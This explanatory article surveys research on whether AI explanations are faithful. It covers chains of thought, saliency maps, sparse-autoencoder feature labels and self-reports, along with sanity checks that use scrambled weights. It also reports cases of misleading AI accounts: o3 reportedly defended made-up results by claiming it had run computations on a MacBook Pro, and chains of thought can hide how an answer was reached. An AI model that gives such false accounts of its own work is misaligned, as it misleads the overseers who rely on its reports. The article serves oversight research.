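# Plausible but wrong explanations in AI oversight

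## Convincing explanations and faithful ones

People who oversee AI systems often have to rely on explanations of what a system did, as well as on its outputs. A developer reads the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. An auditor looks at short labels that describe a model's internal parts, and a doctor may want to know which lines of a patient's record led to a recommendation. Such explanations can be clear and detailed but fail to match what happened inside the model. Often there is no intent to deceive, and researchers call this kind of fluent but false account a confabulation.

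In one example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. As Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), the model combined components that calculate sums with something like a lookup table, including an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but the description left out the lookup table.

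### Plausibility and faithfulness

Much of the literature describes this gap with two terms that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the model's output. The school method of addition is a highly plausible account of what Claude did, but not a very faithful one.

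Jacovi and Goldberg describe a model with an extra component that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Training pushes the component towards text that resembles human reasons but never compares that text with the model's computation, so the explanations may read very well with no guarantee of faithfulness. The researchers worry about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached reason is the model's actual reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that plausibility does not depend on the model being right either, so an explanation can convince a reader of a wrong prediction.

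Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should never measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with reference answers from people, because those describe what the model should have done. If the model made a mistake, a faithful explanation has to describe that mistake.

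Trying to make explanations more plausible can make them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, as a way of explaining what the answer depended on. When prompted to pick out words that looked like evidence before editing, the models made smaller edits that looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful to the models' behaviour.

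Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates what the model computed, so it loses information and will diverge from the computation for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg considered it unproductive to keep refuting methods by finding such counterexamples. They wanted to know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews but not for one that answers questions. They left it to others to develop a scale for measuring faithfulness.

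### Four kinds of explanation

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Each piece of text the model produces depends on everything before it, so the reasoning can shape the answer. Overseers read it to check the steps and find the source of an error. Safety researchers also use it to infer why a model behaved as it did. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

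A chain of thought is false as an explanation if the model reached its answer in some other way, for instance through a memorised pattern or a cue in the prompt that the text never mentions. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in a later step without comment. The written steps could not have led to that answer. Cases like this slightly qualify Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because a careful reader can sometimes catch an unfaithful explanation from the text alone, though a text with no visible flaw may still be unfaithful.

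Saliency maps are pictures or lists of scores that show which parts of an input supposedly drove an output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to score each word in a text. The most direct is to delete or mask the word and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the word. Some other methods fit a simple model that imitates the large one around a single input, and others average the word's contribution over many combinations of words.

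An overseer can use the map to see whether a model relied on relevant evidence or on something it should have ignored, such as a hospital's name on a scan. The map is wrong if the highlighted parts had little effect on the model's output, or if parts with low scores largely determined it. Scores for single words also cannot show when a word matters because it matches another. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence.

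Feature labels describe the inside of a model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each position in the text, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. Later layers work from these lists, so the lists must contain, in some form, what the model has extracted from the text. Single numbers can be hard to interpret because, on a common view, a network represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so concepts have to share them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they treat as standing for one concept each. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list. A model might have a direction for French text, and its activations would contain a lot of that pattern whenever the passage was in French.

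A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of such directions and uses a few of them to rewrite each activation. If x is the activation, the network approximates it as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. Researchers train the network on a very large number of activations to bring the sum close to the original x while keeping almost all of the strengths at zero, which is what "sparse" means. With only a few features used for each activation, each one is more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise.

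The features come without names, so a person or, often, another language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short label, such as "contract law". Auditors can then check which labelled features were active when a model did something unexpected. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) write in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that Anthropic frequently uses tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, in evaluations for its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

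A feature label is false if it misdescribes what activates the feature. The "contract law" feature might respond to any formal document with numbered clauses, or it might miss contracts written in plain English. Even an accurate label doesn't show that the feature affected the output. If a feature labelled "deception" is active when a model gives a suspicious answer, an auditor has found a correlation and needs further evidence before treating the feature as the cause.

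A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own state, reasons or behaviour. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, while a report on a finished answer comes too late to affect it. The two are easy to confuse because both are text from the model about itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) separated them by fixing the model's answer and then asking why the model had chosen it. The study also had to switch off "thinking mode" in its Qwen3 models, because otherwise the report turned into a new round of reasoning.

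Overseers hope self-reports will reveal problems that a model's output does not show. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), for example, describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. A self-report is false when it describes a state, reason or behaviour that was not there. Some false self-reports are obvious. Futurism reported that Transluce, a nonprofit research company, found that OpenAI's o3 model defended made-up results by telling users it ran computations on an external MacBook Pro.

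Other self-reports are much harder to check. Anthropic researchers, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, point out that training data include examples of introspection, so a model can learn to sound introspective whether or not it examines its internal states. They do not rule out that models sometimes introspect.

The four kinds can overlap. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe their own features and the influence of particular input words, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. The resulting self-reports contain what a feature label or a saliency map would, and they may inherit the errors of the method that supplied the training answers.

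### What an explanation can be wrong about

An explanation can be wrong about the model's process, about the input text, or about the world. Suppose a model reads a letter about a patient and advises against ibuprofen. Its explanation is that the letter mentions kidney disease and that ibuprofen can harm damaged kidneys. Both statements are true, but the model advises against ibuprofen for every letter from this clinic and would have done so even if this letter had not mentioned kidney disease. The explanation is wrong about the process, and checking it against the letter and a textbook would not reveal the error.

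If the letter had never mentioned kidneys, the explanation would misstate the input, and anyone with the letter could find the error. If the model instead recommended ibuprofen and explained that the drug protects damaged kidneys, the explanation would make a false and dangerous claim about the world. But it would still be faithful if the model had relied on that claim to make its recommendation.

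Studies that report on "wrong" explanations may be measuring any of these. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu, who distinguishes an accurate description of a model's decision process from a correct argument for solving the task. If a model misreads its input, a faithful description of its computation will repeat the error. Anthropic researchers, also on the Transformer Circuits Thread, name confabulation as a key limitation of natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. The confabulations they describe include false claims about the input. Counting these claims is useful, but the count does not directly measure how well the text describes the model's computation.

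Definitions of faithfulness vary too. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is sound and it also reflects the model's decision process. The explanation that ibuprofen protects damaged kidneys is unfaithful by that standard but faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires only that an explanation reflect the model's decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is more useful for oversight, because someone who wants to correct the model needs to know that it holds a false belief and acts on it.

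### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still be useful

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not make a model interpretable or trustworthy without further verification. Part of their argument is that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, does much of its work in parallel and can reach the same answer by several routes at once, whereas a step-by-step text can follow at most one. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models. The argument is also better support for the claim that explanations are incomplete than for the claim that they are false, since a text could accurately describe one of several real routes.

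Barez and colleagues' argument from consequences is stronger. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the text would try to fix the wrong fault. The researchers would still use chains of thought for communication, but they want tests of whether the written steps affect the answer.

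Barez and colleagues also consider the objection that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A diagnostic model might copy its answer from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine, which still gives a doctor something to verify. They reply that such explanations can lead to over-trust and can hide systematic errors that only an examination of the real computation would reveal.

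Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, take a position closer to the objection. They argue that self-explanations, their term for both chains of thought and explanations given after the fact, can be "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". An actionable explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. In their medical example, a model presents the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor decides. The doctor evaluates the text as an argument, so it does not need to be a record of the model's reasoning.

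They also doubt that existing tests can measure the faithfulness of these explanations. Many of the tests change the input and watch the output, on the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning. But a missing comma can change a language model's answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A model may even still predict a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recognise that this last example can also count against the explanation. If an explanation attributed the prediction to those words, and the model makes the same prediction without them, the explanation did not reflect the real basis for it.

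The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and they present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. This is hard to reconcile with their medical example, where the explanation seems useful whether or not it is faithful. They offer no experiment that would settle the question.

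An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. They imagine a saliency map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this map because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection to the model's reasoning.

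How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on what the reader wants to use the explanation for. A doctor weighing one diagnosis can check the argument against the patient's record and the medical literature, and can ignore how the model produced it. A regulator deciding whether the same model is safe for the next thousand patients has to consider how it reaches its answers, because its future advice depends on that process.

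## Why persuasion alone cannot show that an explanation is true

A regulator cannot find out how a model reaches its answers just by reading an explanation and finding it convincing. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model works, but its plausibility depends only on the text and the reader. If the model were replaced with a different one and the text stayed the same, the reader would find it just as convincing, but it might no longer be faithful.

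The model in the ibuprofen example cited kidney disease but gave the same advice for every letter from the clinic. A second model could give the same advice and explanation because it did respond to the kidney disease. A doctor would find the explanation equally convincing in both cases, although it is true only of the second model. Telling the models apart requires a check that would give different results for each, such as deleting the kidney disease from the letter and asking for advice again.

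A reader's approval can still be indirect evidence that an explanation is faithful, if readers accept faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones. But showing that they do requires some other test to identify the faithful explanations first, and the difference in acceptance may be small.

### How much approval is worth

In a hypothetical set of 100 explanations, 40 are faithful. Readers accept 90% of the faithful ones and 75% of the unfaithful ones, because most of the unfaithful ones also read well. They therefore accept 36 faithful explanations and 45 unfaithful ones, so 44% of the accepted explanations are faithful. This is only slightly higher than the 40% among all 100, so the readers' approval is very weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

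Now imagine a test that examines the model and passes 80% of the faithful explanations and 10% of the others. It passes 32 faithful explanations and 6 unfaithful ones, and 32 of 38 is 84%. This test rejects twice as many faithful explanations as the readers do (8 instead of 4), but it is far more informative because it also rejects nearly all of the unfaithful ones. What matters is the ratio between the two acceptance rates:

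odds of faithfulness after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate for faithful explanations ÷ acceptance rate for unfaithful ones)

The ratio is 1.2 for the readers and 8 for the test. If readers accepted 90% of both groups, their ratio would be 1 and their approval would carry no information.

These rates are invented, and real readers may do better or worse. The result also depends on how many of the 100 explanations were faithful. If only 10 were, about 12% of the explanations readers accepted would be faithful, or 47% with the better test.

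The problem grows when someone generates many explanations and keeps the most convincing one. Suppose that plausibility and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.3 across 100 candidate explanations. The most plausible candidate will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for plausibility, but its expected faithfulness is only 0.3 × 2.5, or about 0.75, standard deviations above the mean. It reads better than almost any explanation a person would normally see, but that level of faithfulness is higher than only about 77% of candidates. In roughly one case in five, the chosen explanation would be less faithful than the average candidate.

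This calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, that both qualities follow a normal distribution, and that the correlation is as strong among the most plausible candidates as among the rest. Under these assumptions, selecting for plausibility improves faithfulness a little. With 10,000 candidates, the winner would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average on plausibility but only 1.2 on faithfulness, so it would have improved much less than it seemed to readers. If the correlation weakens at the top, for instance because the most plausible texts are polished in ways unrelated to the model, even this small gain could disappear.

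### When several explanations fit

Testing explanations against the model's behaviour, instead of relying on readers' judgement, helps, but more than one explanation may pass the test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, a complete record of a model's outputs would be enough to determine how it reasons, but two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside.

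Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single out one value for it. An explanation is non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations meet the chosen standard equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this, because these explanations all predict the same data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher wants to find the circuit, meaning the part of the network that produces the behaviour, and tests each candidate by setting everything outside it to 0. The output still equals X when only A is left, when only B is left, and when both are left, so all three explanations pass the test perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not single one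 out, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and play identical roles in the network.

Intervening on a single unit distinguishes these explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1. The explanation that only B matters predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving only the circuit that contains both units. The researcher knew where to intervene in this example, but finding the right interventions in a large network, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, is an unsolved problem.

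In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

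The researchers found 85 circuits that could each reproduce the network's outputs on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which run the network on one input, replace the activity of the chosen units with their activity on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two of 56 possible algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. So incompatible explanations can also pass a causal test.

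The totals Méloux and colleagues report overstate the difficulty for some purposes. They count the same algorithm in two different places in the network as two incompatible explanations, but an overseer may not care which units carry out a step. Disagreement about which algorithm the network uses is harder to dismiss.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. These counts come from toy networks and do not carry over to large language models, where nobody can enumerate the possibilities. But Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

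Even interchange interventions depend on an assumption about how a network stores information. They require a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, which researchers usually restrict to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild conditions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs. In their experiments, they found such maps even for language models with random weights. A perfect score therefore means little unless researchers report how complex a map they allowed. That complexity may itself be informative, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed.

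### Stating what an explanation claims

The explanations themselves can be ambiguous. "This is the model's refusal feature" could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the feature tends to be active when the model refuses, that changing it changes how often the model refuses, or that it caused one particular refusal.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should specify the quantity they are trying to measure, which statisticians call the estimand. They should also say which interventions would reveal it and which rival explanations their evidence cannot rule out. Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and apply it to refusal:

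| Kind of evidence | What a researcher does | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Predicts refusals from the activations at one layer | Someone can read refusal off that layer |
| Intervention | Replaces those activations and measures refusals | Changing the layer changes refusals under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Asks which change would have made the model refuse one harmful request that it answered | That change would have caused a refusal in that case |

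Evidence of one kind does not establish the claims in the rows below it. Activations might predict refusal only because an earlier part of the model affects both. An intervention that produces refusals shows one way to control them, but the model may normally produce them another way. A correct answer about one request may not apply to the next.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how a reader understands verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning to claim causation, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings. Loose wording still matters because an overseer may take "encodes" to mean that the model will behave in a certain way.

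### What scores for inputs can reveal

Saliency maps look more precise than sentences because they consist of numbers, but the numbers may not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a large group of methods, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. (In this literature a "feature" is a part of the input, such as a word or a patient's age.)

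The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's output for an average or blank input. It is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorems also require the possible models to be moderately varied, which neural networks easily satisfy.

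A model with one input shows why completeness can be a problem. Suppose the model outputs 0 at the baseline input of 0, and 1 at the actual input of 1. Any complete method must give the input a score equal to the change in output, 1 − 0 = 1. The score is the same whether the output is still rising at the actual input or has already peaked and is falling. Someone who took the positive score to mean that a slightly larger input would raise the output would be right in the first case but wrong in the second.

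Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also affects models with many inputs. Conclusions drawn from complete and linear scores can be no better than random guessing for some questions about how a model behaves around an input. These include whether the model relies on an irrelevant part of the input, and what a rejected loan applicant could change to get a different decision.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not that they fail for every model, and they don't rule out other approaches. By definition, a gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change in an input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs. For example, an auditor can measure whether income affects a loan decision by varying the income and recording the model's decisions, though this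 may take many queries.

Later writers sometimes state the result too broadly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorems are narrower. Sarpong and Commey conclude, more defensibly, that every method depends on choices, such as the baseline, that users should report with the scores. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

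Other proofs concern inputs that carry the same information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (able to rank every pair of inputs). For example, if age and years of work experience are nearly interchangeable, one trained model may rely on age and an equally accurate one on experience, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. Averaging over many models gives a more stable ranking, but it describes the group, and an overseer usually has to answer for one deployed model.

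### Whether there has to be one right explanation

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model, so it may not matter whether it is true. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could be similar.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of this view but makes it stricter. Researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have fixed those choices, how well an explanation performs is objective. If several explanations perform equally well, researchers should report all of them.

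The network with two copying units shows that an explanation's usefulness depends on its purpose. Any of the three explanations works for someone who only wants to predict the network's output. But an engineer who wants to stop the network from outputting 1 will fail if they believe that only A matters and disable just that unit, because B will keep producing the same output.

Joshi and colleagues object that an explanation that is useful in one setting may not be useful in another. It may happen to agree with the model on the test cases, then fail when the inputs change. This is a serious limitation for oversight, where people often want explanations because they cannot test every situation in advance. A pragmatist can add changed conditions to the tests, but then has to specify which changes the explanation should hold under and check it against the model under those changes.

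## Checks against models with scrambled weights

Any explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses everything it has learned. To test this, researchers explain the trained model, replace its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones, explain the scrambled model in the same way, and compare the two explanations. If they differ little, the original explanation did not depend on what the model learned.

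Suppose a saliency map for a tumour-detection model highlights the rim of a dark patch on a scan. A radiologist may find this convincing because the patch is a tumour. But if the map still highlights the same rim after the model's weights are scrambled, when the model can no longer distinguish a tumour from a shadow, the highlight came from the scan rather than from anything the model had learned about tumours.

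### Saliency maps that barely changed

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They scrambled the weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, in 17 stages, working back from the output layer until no trained weights were left. They also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

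| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find broad regions that support the answer | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change but the object stays visible |
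| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one | Signs change but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backprop | Calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Almost no change |

The results for Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depend on whether the maps include the sign of each score. A positive score counts as evidence for the model's answer and a negative score as evidence against it. With the signs included, the correlation between maps from the original and scrambled models fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layers. But many displays show only the size of each score, and the maps remained similar when compared that way. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable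 after several stages of scrambling.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that shuffled the training labels instead of scrambling the weights, so a picture of a 0 might be labelled as any digit. They trained a new network on the shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map cannot explain how images relate to labels. The researchers compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and finding that the explanations stay the same.

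The gradient and GradCAM maps changed in this test too. The Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake the shuffled-label network's Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

### Why an outline looks like a reason

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. The edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. People expect a good bird classifier to rely on the bird, so an outline of the bird looks right to them even if the classifier identified the species from the branch the bird was sitting on.

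Edges can appear in a map even when the network is untrained. The researchers analysed a network with one random filter that looks at patches of the image three pixels wide and three pixels high. The gradient at each pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. In a uniform area, such as clear sky, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the gradient and makes the edge stand out.

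Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a further problem. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, and zero times any gradient is zero, so only the digit can appear in the map, whatever the network has learned.

### Whether the test is fair to saliency maps

Such failures still occur. Saini and Manikandan (2026) ran the weight test in *FedXCrop* on a network that identifies crop diseases from leaf photographs. They compared GradCAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. After they scrambled the final classification layer and the block before it, the SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for GradCAM. The test covered only one network and 40 images of apple leaves.

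SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on a lesion in 62% of diseased leaves, compared with 32% for GradCAM. This had made SmoothGrad look like the better method for finding disease, but lesions contrast strongly with healthy tissue, so a map that mostly followed colour and texture would highlight them too.

Saini and Manikandan conclude that much of the SmoothGrad map reflects the image and not what the classifier learned. But when they scrambled the next few blocks as well, the correlation dropped to 0.32, which would not have happened if the map had only followed the image. This suggests a slightly different conclusion, that the maps depended on visual patterns the middle of the network had learned, but hardly at all on the layers that turn those patterns into a diagnosis. That is still a serious fault for an agronomist who wants to know why the model chose one disease over another.

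Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why scrambling only the top of a network can give misleading results. They write the model as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g for the scrambled layers above them. If φ does not respond to some pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel whatever g does. A faithful map should therefore give it a low score both before and after scrambling. In their experiments, areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant throughout. Some networks also have connections that carry activations around a layer, so that scrambling the layer changes the model's outputs less than one might expect. A faithful map of a model that has barely changed should barely change either.

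Guided Backprop still fails the check despite this objection, because its maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer. The objection does mean that results from partial scrambling are hard to interpret unless researchers also report how much the model's outputs changed.

Binder and colleagues also criticise how researchers compare maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, depends on how far two maps vary together from pixel to pixel. Two pictures of unrelated random noise do not vary together, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as a very good result. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would pass easily. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of the gradient method's good result. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods. They also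 cite later studies in which Integrated Gradients passed once the comparison kept the signs, and in which the same method passed or failed depending on the task.

Guided Backprop does badly when researchers scramble the model's weights, but in tests that hide parts of the image, it predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a similar pattern. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 88% of images for Guided Backprop and 80% for Integrated Gradients, though Zimmermann and Loho had tuned the layer only for Guided Backprop.

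Both results can be right. Classifiers often rely on the outlines of objects, so a map that always marks outlines will often mark pixels that matter. But it would still mark outlines if the model switched to using the background, and an overseer looking for that kind of fault needs a map that changes when the model does.

### Features found in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some of these versions, they matched the mean and variance of the random weights to those of the trained ones.

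A language model then wrote labels for a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict where the features would be active. The predictions were often about as accurate for random models as for trained ones, particularly among the larger models. The researchers also tested a trained model that received a new random vector every time a word appeared, so its input did not identify the word. The predictions for this model were close to chance.

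The test of saliency maps compares the explanations themselves, but Heap and colleagues compared how well the explanations scored. Average scores were similar for random and trained models, even though their features differed. Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few. One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, which sounds like a concept a language model might learn. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broader features also had accurate labels.

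Random models can score well because they inherit structure from their input. Suppose z is a list that records which of many possible concepts or words are present in a text, with nearly every entry at zero. If each has its own direction, and the matrix D holds those directions, the input to a layer is x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same. A sparse autoencoder may recover z from the output even though W has learned nothing. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which sometimes made the structure look even sparser in small experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models, but the near-chance result for words with no fixed vector suggests that consistent input is important.

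A label for a feature of a random model can therefore be accurate, for example if the feature responds to the word "small" and the label mentions that word. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the input the way most words are.

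### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers fixed one part at random values and trained the other. In a milder version they let the directions move during training but kept each one close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

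They compared these with fully trained autoencoders in three ways. They measured how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder could reproduce, and how well the best single feature detected a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. They also tested whether swapping features could edit one fact without disturbing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still describes Parisians as French speakers. These are results for one autoencoder design on Google's Gemma-2-2B model:

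| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across several models and layers, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the random baselines at reproducing activations in all 30 comparisons, at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders. But the gaps were often small, and a developer who saw only a score of 0.69 for concept detection would have no reason to suspect that the directions were random.

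The milder version is also less random than it sounds. A direction d with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so d can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept the model really uses. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces that figure to about 0.3, the score for editing facts fell only to 0.68. The freedom to learn explains some of the baseline's success but probably not most of it.

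The random encoder is the most relevant comparison for feature labels, because a label describes when a feature is active and the encoder determines that. Autoencoders whose directions stayed near their random start had label scores almost as high as trained ones (0.88 versus 0.90), but their encoders had still been trained. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so training the encoder clearly made features easier to label.

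The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the directions and the best found 43%. They mostly missed the rare ones. This is worrying for auditors, who are often looking for something a model does only occasionally.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

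In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result for a language model with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive.

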